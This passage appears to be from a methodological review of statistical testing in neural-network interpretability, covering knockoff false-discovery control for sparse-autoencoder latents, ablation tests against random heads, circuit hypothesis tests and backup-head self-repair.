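The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents scored at or above it. At most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower, because (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3%, which meets the target, and (1 + 12)/129 is 10.1%, which does not. Barring ties, there must have been exactly 11. With ten or fewer, the next lower threshold would have added only one latent, positive or negative, and still met the target, so the procedure would have used a lower threshold.

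The difference between 129 and 11 is the strongest evidence in the experiment. If none of the latents carried information about sentiment and the copies were good, the two numbers would be about equal.

### One list and the average over many lists

The FDR is an average over many lists, so controlling it at 10% doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of a single list is false. Enkhbayar therefore overstates the guarantee in writing that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *NeuralFDR*, call the share of false discoveries in a single list the false discovery *proportion*. A procedure that produced a perfect list half the time and a list with 20% false entries the other half would have an FDR of 10%.

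A coin-tossing model gives a rough idea of the variation. Suppose the copies are perfect and useless latents produce all the negative scores. The threshold stops just before the twelfth negative score, so the number of useless latents among the 129 should behave like the number of heads that come up before the twelfth tail. That number averages 12 and lies between 4 and 23 about 95% of the time, so the share of false labels in this list could easily be anywhere from 3% to 18%.

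The copies also contain random noise, so a new random seed would probably produce a somewhat different list. Enkhbayar reports results from one seed. Repeating the procedure with more seeds would show which of the 129 latents appear consistently.

### A Gaussian model of sparse activations

The guarantee requires an accurate model of how the latents vary together. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the abstract that the Gaussian is a stand-in for the true distribution, but later states that the method makes no assumption of normality. Knockoffs in general don't require normality, but these do, because the Gaussian formula reproduces only averages and covariances.

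SAE latents are far from Gaussian. Latent 26371, which has the third-highest score, is never negative, is active on 5.2% of the sentences, and has an average activation of 0.161. A Gaussian variable with the same average and variance would be negative at least 40% of the time and almost never exactly zero. Such a copy would be easy to distinguish from the original, which violates the first condition.

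Gaussian copies can create false discoveries. Suppose that latent A is active whenever latent B exceeds a certain level, and that sentiment depends on whether B exceeds that level. Once B is known, A adds no information about sentiment. But the classifier uses a weighted sum, which can't turn B into a yes-or-no variable, so it gives A a large weight. The Gaussian copy of A doesn't reproduce A's jump when B crosses that level, so it gets less weight, and the procedure is likely to select A.

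How often this happened is unknown. Copies with the right covariances may be good enough for a classifier that uses only weighted sums. One could check by generating artificial labels from, say, 100 known latents and counting how many other latents the procedure selects, but Enkhbayar reports no such test.

The Gaussian assumption clearly mattered in a different statistical problem. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, simulated intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. For a term that measures how far a regression slope departs from a model's local sensitivity, the intervals contained the true value 96% to 97% of the time with Gaussian data, but only 82% to 84% with data resembling SAE activations. Intervals for the effects of ablation hardly changed.

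### Latents missing from the list

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. But the procedure limits only false positives. A latent that carries information about sentiment can still miss the threshold because its effect is small or because its copy resembles it too closely.

Judging by the signs of the scores, more than 129 latents are probably informative. Of the 512 scores, 332 are positive and at most 180 are negative. If useless latents split evenly between positive and negative scores, they account for at most about 180 of the positive ones. That leaves 152 informative latents, give or take about 40, or 30% of the total. The estimate would be higher if some scores are exactly zero, and it depends on the copies as much as the list does.

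The null hypothesis for each latent is that it adds no information about sentiment once the other 511 are known, so a redundant latent can satisfy it even if it is informative. If two latents respond to "awful" in exactly the same way, neither adds anything to the other, and both satisfy the null hypothesis despite detecting a negative word. This could be common, since SAEs can split one concept over several latents.

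A latent can satisfy the null hypothesis and still be a real feature. For example, a latent that reliably detects dates would satisfy it, because dates are only weakly related to whether a reviewer liked a film. Conversely, the procedure could correctly select a latent that tracks some quirk of these reviews, or one that stands in for a better sentiment detector among the 32,256 untested latents.

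Enkhbayar also treats the latents with the most negative scores, down to −0.445, as "actively misleading". A simpler explanation is that they are useless latents, about half of which should score below zero by chance. The procedure uses such scores to estimate its false discoveries, so their presence is not evidence that these latents mislead.

### Separation that the threshold created

As further evidence, Enkhbayar reports that the selected latents have an average score of 0.363, which is 5.40 times the average absolute score of the rejected ones (0.067). The difference between the groups is 1.79 standard deviations. This comparison is circular, because the same scores determined which latents were selected.

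The separation Enkhbayar found means little, because random numbers can produce a larger one. If we draw numbers from a Gaussian centred on zero and select the top 25%, the selected numbers differ from the rest by 2.7 standard deviations, calculated in the same way. The ratio of averages would be 2.0, so the observed 5.40 does reflect a long tail of high scores. But Enkhbayar treats 2 to 3 as the usual threshold for a meaningful ratio, and pure noise would reach the bottom of that range.

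The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% is also hard to interpret because it was measured on the training sentences. According to the main text, the classifier used all the originals and copies, but a figure caption gives the same accuracy for the selected latents alone. The difference matters because an ordinary linear classifier with 1,024 columns of noise would fit about 72% of 4,096 random labels, while one with 129 columns would fit about 57%. The penalty on the weights would lower both figures. Testing the classifier on new sentences would show how much of its accuracy comes from fitting noise.

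### Significance tests for groups of neurons

Hod and colleagues had already used false discovery control in 2021, for groups of neurons in image classifiers. They linked neurons by the size of the weights between them or by the correlation of their activations, then divided the resulting graph into clusters. Among other things, they tested whether removing a cluster reduced accuracy more than removing its matched controls.

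Each cluster's rank among its 19 controls gives a value *p*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1. Hod and colleagues combined the *n* values for a network into

Fisher statistic = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>.

Clusters no different from random groups would give a statistic of about 0.98. The logarithm gives the most weight to the lowest values, so a few exceptional clusters can raise the statistic considerably. Hod and colleagues converted the statistics to p-values and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a target false discovery rate of 5%.

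For accuracy loss, the statistics were generally high and significant. In VGG-16, a large image classifier, they ranged from 1.66 to 2.54, depending on how the clusters were formed. But a typical cluster wasn't always more important than a random group. In a smaller network of the same type, one clustering method had a statistic of 1.50, probably because of a few important clusters, although its typical cluster did only about half as much damage as the random groups.

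Hod and colleagues also found that a single synthetic image could often activate a whole cluster more strongly than it could activate a random group, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related visual features. But the effects of removing a cluster were rarely more concentrated in particular image classes than the effects of removing a random group.

The 5% target applies to statements such as "this method finds unusually important clusters in this network". It doesn't mean that 95% of the clusters have a function. Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to choose networks and clusters for closer study, and the evidence supports that use.

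### Corrections that can't repair the wrong null

False discovery control can fail badly if the null hypothesis doesn't match the label. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) measured how each of the 1,600 heads in Qwen3-14B affects the model's choice of diagnosis codes for hospital patients. To calibrate the method, Saha Roy also ran it at places in the text where the model wasn't choosing a code, with a random letter as the target. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a 5% false discovery rate still found 309 heads with a positive effect and 282 with a negative one, together 37% of all heads.

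Removing a head can change the probability of many tokens at once, so these heads may well have real effects, but not on the choice of a code. The null hypothesis was that a head has no effect at all. It should have been that the head matters no more for this choice than elsewhere, so Saha Roy subtracted each head's effect at the calibration points. Testing one half of those points against the other then produced no discoveries. This shows that the new comparison doesn't generate false labels from noise, but some heads it selects for a real decision could still have the wrong label.

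Significant results can also accompany labels that are poor guides to when a neuron is active. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) examined 64 neurons in an image classifier and confirmed the labels of 32, because each was active on at least 80% of the images of its concept. Of these, 29 also passed a significance test at 0.05, when chance alone would have produced one or two. The neuron labelled "snowy mountain" showed a real difference, but it was active on 53% of the other images as well as 95% of the images of snowy mountains.

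### What stronger tests control for

One remedy is to require a large effect as well as a low p-value. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) tests labels on held-out images and accepts one only if the p-value is below 0.05 and Cliff's delta, a measure of effect size, is at least 0.33. A delta of 0.33 means the neuron has about a 67% chance of being more active on a random image that fits the label than on a random one that doesn't.

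*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks latents by their association with a concept on one dataset and tests them on another, which avoids circular selection. It also compares each candidate with latents that have similar firing rates, so a latent can't pass merely because it is active often.

A search over many neurons and many concepts needs to correct for the number of neuron-concept pairs tested. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, searched for neurons that respond to a single diagnosis code in TabPFN, a model for tabular data. They applied a Bonferroni correction for all pairs and reported the best pair for each of four prediction tasks. Two of the four were significant (p = 0.000002 and p = 0.006). Their calculation assumes that scores are independent across neurons and across codes, which they acknowledge is unrealistic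 because codes form a hierarchy and neurons share layers.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead calculate a margin of error that holds for all candidate labels at once. For accuracy, with *n* images, *C* candidate concepts and an allowed error probability δ, the margin is

√(ln(2*C*/δ) / (2*n*)).

With 50,000 images, 1,473 concepts and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.01. For AUC, the score that INVERT uses, the margin also depends on how common the concept is. For a class with only 50 of the 50,000 images, it is 0.33, so a label would need an AUC above 0.83 for us to be sure it beats chance. The bound is valid but very conservative, since a Bonferroni-corrected test would require an AUC of only about 0.67.

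Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They resample the images 100 times, rerun the labelling method each time, and report the smallest set of most frequent labels that together account for at least 95 runs. A neuron with five labels in its set needs more data or a vaguer description. Their guarantee that the set contains the right label assumes that this label is among the candidates and fits better than the others by some margin. Their proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all draw from the same images.

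### Knockoffs compared with ablation tests

A test based on ablation can select very different latents from a test based on association. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* tested 89 latents in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must name the recipient of an object. The method compares the model's output with and without each latent and accumulates the evidence in an *e-value*, which averages at most 1 if the latent is unnecessary. Researchers can stop collecting data at any time without invalidating the result.

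A variant of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then controls the false discovery rate regardless of how the latents depend on each other. To select six of 89 latents at a target rate of 5%, each of the six must have an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. Khera found six such latents, and five of them had published descriptions that fit the task. Gaussian knockoffs selected none on the same data.

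The Gaussian model may not have caused this result. With the threshold formula that Enkhbayar used and a target false discovery rate of 5%, knockoffs must select either at least 20 latents or none. If Khera used the same formula and only six latents mattered, knockoffs would almost certainly have selected none, even with perfect copies.

Guo and colleagues found a similar gap between association and effect in four language models. They selected latents for 11 tasks with an importance score and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They then compared two predictions of how adding a small amount of a latent's direction to the last token's activations would change the model's output. One came from a regression of the output on the latent's score, and the other from the model's gradients. The effect predicted from the gradients was typically 3% to 5% as large as the one predicted from the regression.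 When they made these small changes for 380 latents chosen by regression weight, the gradient prediction was more accurate every time.

One of their examples, chosen after they saw the overall results, uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent ranked first for this task hardly changed that probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

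## Ablation compared with random heads and random circuits

An association between a component and a concept doesn't show that the network uses the component, so researchers usually respond to doubts about a label by ablating the component. They have disabled induction heads, zeroed inactive heads and removed language neurons to see what stopped working. But ablation needs a null model too, because removing almost any component changes the output a little. The damage supports a label only if it exceeds the damage from removing comparable components, and even then the ablation may have disrupted something other than the labelled function.

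### Five heads against 1,000 random draws

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 200 prompts. Each prompt listed four unrelated words and then repeated the first three, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang zeroed one head at a time and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. To avoid circular selection, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 of the prompts and measured their effects on the other 100.

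On the new prompts, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, so this drop multiplies the word's probability by e<sup>−0.412</sup>, or 0.66. A typical probability would fall from 44% to 29%.

Huang compared this with 1,000 random groups of five heads and 1,000 layer-matched groups, which contained none of the selected five. Layer could matter because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where a change can affect all later layers. Huang then repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads.

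| Average effect of removing one head (nats) | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, loss on copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, loss on copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Layer-matched heads, loss on copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, loss on copying minus loss on arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, loss on copying minus loss on arithmetic | 0.011 | 0.023 |

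Ablating the selected heads damaged copying more than ablating any of the random or layer-matched groups. The p-value is therefore 1/1,001, or about 0.001, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws. The selected heads clearly matter more for these prompts than other heads do, and neither chance nor their position in the network explains the difference.

### Damage to copying or general damage

The last two rows of the table test whether the effect is specific to copying. The comparison task was adding two numbers between 1 and 20. In GPT-2 small, ablating the selected heads raised the loss by 0.139 nats more on copying than on arithmetic, so it must have raised the loss on arithmetic by about 0.27 nats. Ablating random heads raised it by about 0.02 nats. The selected heads therefore matter much more than random heads for both tasks.

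Their specificity to copying had a p-value of 0.078 against random heads. Huang then reran the experiment with 500 examples per task, having decided in advance to report the result whatever it was. The difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, specificity was clear (p = 0.001), so the heads this procedure selects may be specialised in one model but not another.

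Arithmetic is an imperfect comparison because GPT-2 small answered none of the additions correctly, so removing a head couldn't damage its ability to add. The losses might instead mean that the model became less likely to answer with a number. A better comparison would be a task that the model can do and that differs from copying only in the function under test.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) keeps a head only if removing it hurts performance more on the target retrieval task than on three matched conditions. It also tests whether a head responds to text that mentions networking terms but contains no real record.

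### An ablation that removes a mixture of heads

Huang found a programming error in an existing ablation script. An attention layer computes each head's output separately, then a matrix called the output projection mixes these outputs into the channels that the rest of the network uses. The script zeroed a block of channels after the mixing, so it didn't remove any single head.

Suppose a layer has two heads with outputs of 3 and 5, and the projection produces two channels:

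first channel = head 1 + 2 × head 2 = 13,

second channel = head 1 − head 2 = −2.

Removing head 1 requires setting the head's output to zero before the projection, which leaves channels of 10 and −5. The faulty script would set the first channel to zero, leaving channels of 0 and −2. That deletes head 2's contribution to the first channel and keeps head 1's contribution to the second.

In GPT-2 small, the two methods measured nearly uncorrelated effects for the same heads (r = 0.057), and their top-five lists had no head in common. The low correlation is stronger evidence of disagreement than the lack of overlap, because two unrelated top-five lists would have no head in common 84% of the time.

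A comparison with random draws might not reveal this error. The faulty script also intervenes in a consistent way, so the "heads" it ranks highest could easily beat random ones on new prompts. It is more reliable to test directly, as Huang's code does, whether the intervention changes the chosen head's output before the projection and nothing else there.

### Accuracy near 0% and 100%

Huang measured log-probability because accuracy can hide large effects. GPT-2 small copied the correct word on 99.5% of prompts. If the correct word has a probability of 44% and the runner-up has 10%, the correct word will usually still rank first after its probability drops to 29%. Accuracy then stays the same, although the correct word's probability has fallen by about a third.

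Accuracy that starts at 0% can't fall, so an ablation that ruined arithmetic would look harmless. Xu's group ablations started from accuracies of 1% to 5%, close to this floor. Log-probability can still change in both cases.

### Three strict tests for circuits

Researchers also label *circuits*, which are sets of components and the connections between them, called edges, that supposedly perform a task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two are in small transformers that a compiler built from a known program, so the correct circuit is certain. The other four come from trained models:

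- the induction circuit, in a two-layer transformer;
- the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, in a four-layer transformer;
- the greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, in GPT-2 small;
- the indirect object circuit, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", also in GPT-2 small.

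The equivalence test runs the circuit without the rest of the model. If the circuit is as good as the full model, it should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts, and Shi and colleagues allow anything from 40% to 60%. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are still statistically related to the full model's. If they are, the circuit is missing something relevant to the task.

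The minimality test is meant to find unnecessary edges in a circuit. It adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and measures the change. Repeating this gives a range of effects for edges that are presumably useless. An edge of the published circuit counts as unnecessary if the test shows that its effect doesn't exceed the 90th percentile of the random edges' effects.

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts on which the circuit outscored the model) | Independence | Minimality |
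|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail (3%) | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail (10%) | fail | unclear |
| Greater-than | fail (7%) | fail | fail |
| Indirect object | fail (24%) | fail | fail |

The docstring result is unclear because the main text reports a pass, but in the appendix fewer than half of this circuit's edges stand out from random ones. The failures in minimality are substantial, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20% of the indirect object circuit's without making either less faithful to the model.

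A circuit passes these tests unless the data show a problem, so a small dataset makes passing easier. The induction circuit passed the independence test on only 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real dependence. A circuit can also fail the equivalence test because of a small difference, since the test does not measure the size of the difference. For example, a circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail because it never outscored the model.

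### Random circuits of different sizes

Shi and colleagues also propose two tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit reproduces the model's scores more closely than random circuits do, and the partial necessity test checks whether removing it does more damage than removing random circuits. To pass with 100 random circuits, a published circuit has to beat at least 96 of them, which is enough to show that it would beat more than 90% of random circuits in general.

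How much a pass shows depends on how one draws the random circuits. Random circuits of the same size are easy to beat, because a few random edges will rarely form a complete route for the information that a task needs. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) takes circuits that distinguish living things from objects in four models and compares them with random edge sets of the same size. In GPT-2, the circuit had a faithfulness of 86%, and the random sets scored 88 percentage points lower, so they recovered nothing. Beating such sets rules out little beyond the possibility that any small set of edges would do.

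Larger random circuits are harder to beat. The docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the model's edges, and the greater-than and indirect object circuits beat random circuits containing 90%. The 90% result partly reflects how many edges a published circuit has, because a random circuit that contains most of the model will still nearly always lack some part of a large published circuit. If each edge had a 90% chance of being in a random circuit, the chance of including every edge of a published circuit would be 8% for a 24-edge circuit and about 1 in 57 billion for a 235-edge circuit.

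Shi and colleagues account for this by calculating how often a random circuit contains the entire published one. If the published circuit is solely responsible for the model's performance on the task, a random circuit should match its faithfulness about that often. By this standard, the induction circuit is closer to the ideal than the docstring circuit, although the two look alike in the plain comparison.

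It also matters where the random edges come from. When Shi and colleagues drew them only from outside the published circuit, removing any of the four published circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. When they drew from the whole model, so that a random circuit could include some of the published edges, the docstring circuit no longer passed the test.

They also found that removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the greater-than or indirect object circuit. This happened when they replaced the removed signals with signals from an altered prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. Replacing everything probably does less damage because it amounts to running the intact model on the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts.

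The replacement method can even reverse which of two circuits looks better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made equal-sized variants of published circuits and checked whether the variant with the higher faithfulness score also agreed more often with the model's answers on new prompts. For the greater-than circuit, the higher-scoring variant agreed less often in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

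Their measure of which variant is worse also uses signals from other prompts, so it may favour that method. But if the replacement method can change the ranking this much, a circuit could pass the sufficiency test with one method and fail it with another.

### A circuit can pass with the wrong label

Passing this test supports the claim that a set of components matters more for a task than random sets drawn in a particular way, when components are removed by a particular method. It doesn't show that the label correctly describes what the set does.

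Huang's five heads, for example, may not be induction heads, even though the copying task is a minimal case of induction. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the roles that earlier research assigned to heads in GPT-2 small, and none of the five is among the four induction heads on that list. One of the five, head 10 in layer 0, is listed as a duplicate-token head. Huang therefore claims only that the five heads affect the task more than matched heads do, not that they perform induction.

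The known induction heads may still help with copying, since removing one head at a time can miss heads that duplicate each other's work.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show the same problem for whole circuits. They used an automated method to find circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models. They ran it three times per model on each of five token samples, four from frequency bands ranging from rare to common and one mixed, and obtained 75 circuits.

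The circuits for different bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But the edges specific to one band also helped with the others, so labelling one of the circuits "the circuit for copying rare words" would have been an easy mistake. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the method had found different samples of one mechanism.

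Their tests can detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue and, using the same methods, found that the two rules used different circuits. For the frequency bands, they can't exclude very small differences or specialisation within a component. Testing each circuit on the other bands exposed the wrong label, which a comparison with random edges would probably have missed because each circuit does help with its own band.

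### Backup heads and correct labels that fail

A correct label can also fail an ablation test. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported the discovery of the indirect object circuit and labelled three of its heads "name movers" because they attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. The evidence for the label is good. Given a name, each of these heads promoted it into the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

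Yet removing all three reduced the model's preference for the correct name by only 5%. Other heads took over, and Wang and colleagues named eight of them "backup name movers". A researcher who relied on ablation alone might have concluded that the three original heads hardly mattered.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this takeover in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the correct and the wrong name from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Tests like Huang's, which remove one head at a time, miss this extra damage.

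*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation of this kind in another model, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for the ablation of single heads in several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between texts. They argue that ablation will usually still identify the most important heads, since a few heads matter far more than the rest, but may misclassify borderline ones. Their impression is that ablating induction heads and previous-token heads does not trigger this compensation, which would make ablation more trustworthy for those labels.

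Part of the compensation happens without any backup component switching on. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds *x* to the score of a word and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3*x*.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this explains self-repair in general. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In 68 of the 81 later components they tested, the contribution to the answer changed roughly in proportion to the signal from one or two key neurons, and 52 of the 68 worked against that signal. Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups respond more strongly as more name movers disappear would fit this account. So far, though, the account has had few tests outside true-or-false judgements.

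Ahmad and colleagues also show that zeroing a component can distort its signal rather than just remove it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. Replacing either value with the midpoint, 4, removes the information about which statement the model was given. Setting the activation to 0 produces a stronger "false" signal than the false statement does.

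Zeroing a head changes its output more when its typical output is far from zero. Random heads from the same layers may have typical outputs much closer to zero than those of the selected heads, so matched controls don't correct for this difference. Zeroing the selected heads could then do more damage partly because it changes their outputs more.

Gong and colleagues used a stricter null that keeps the amount of damage roughly constant. They ranked heads by how much more each one mattered after they removed the name movers. A documented backup head ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they removed heads one at a time from the intact model.

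They then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in overall change to the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the figure was 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The backups' response therefore depends on which heads are missing and not only on the amount of damage to the model. This is better evidence for the name movers' label than their small effect on the task.
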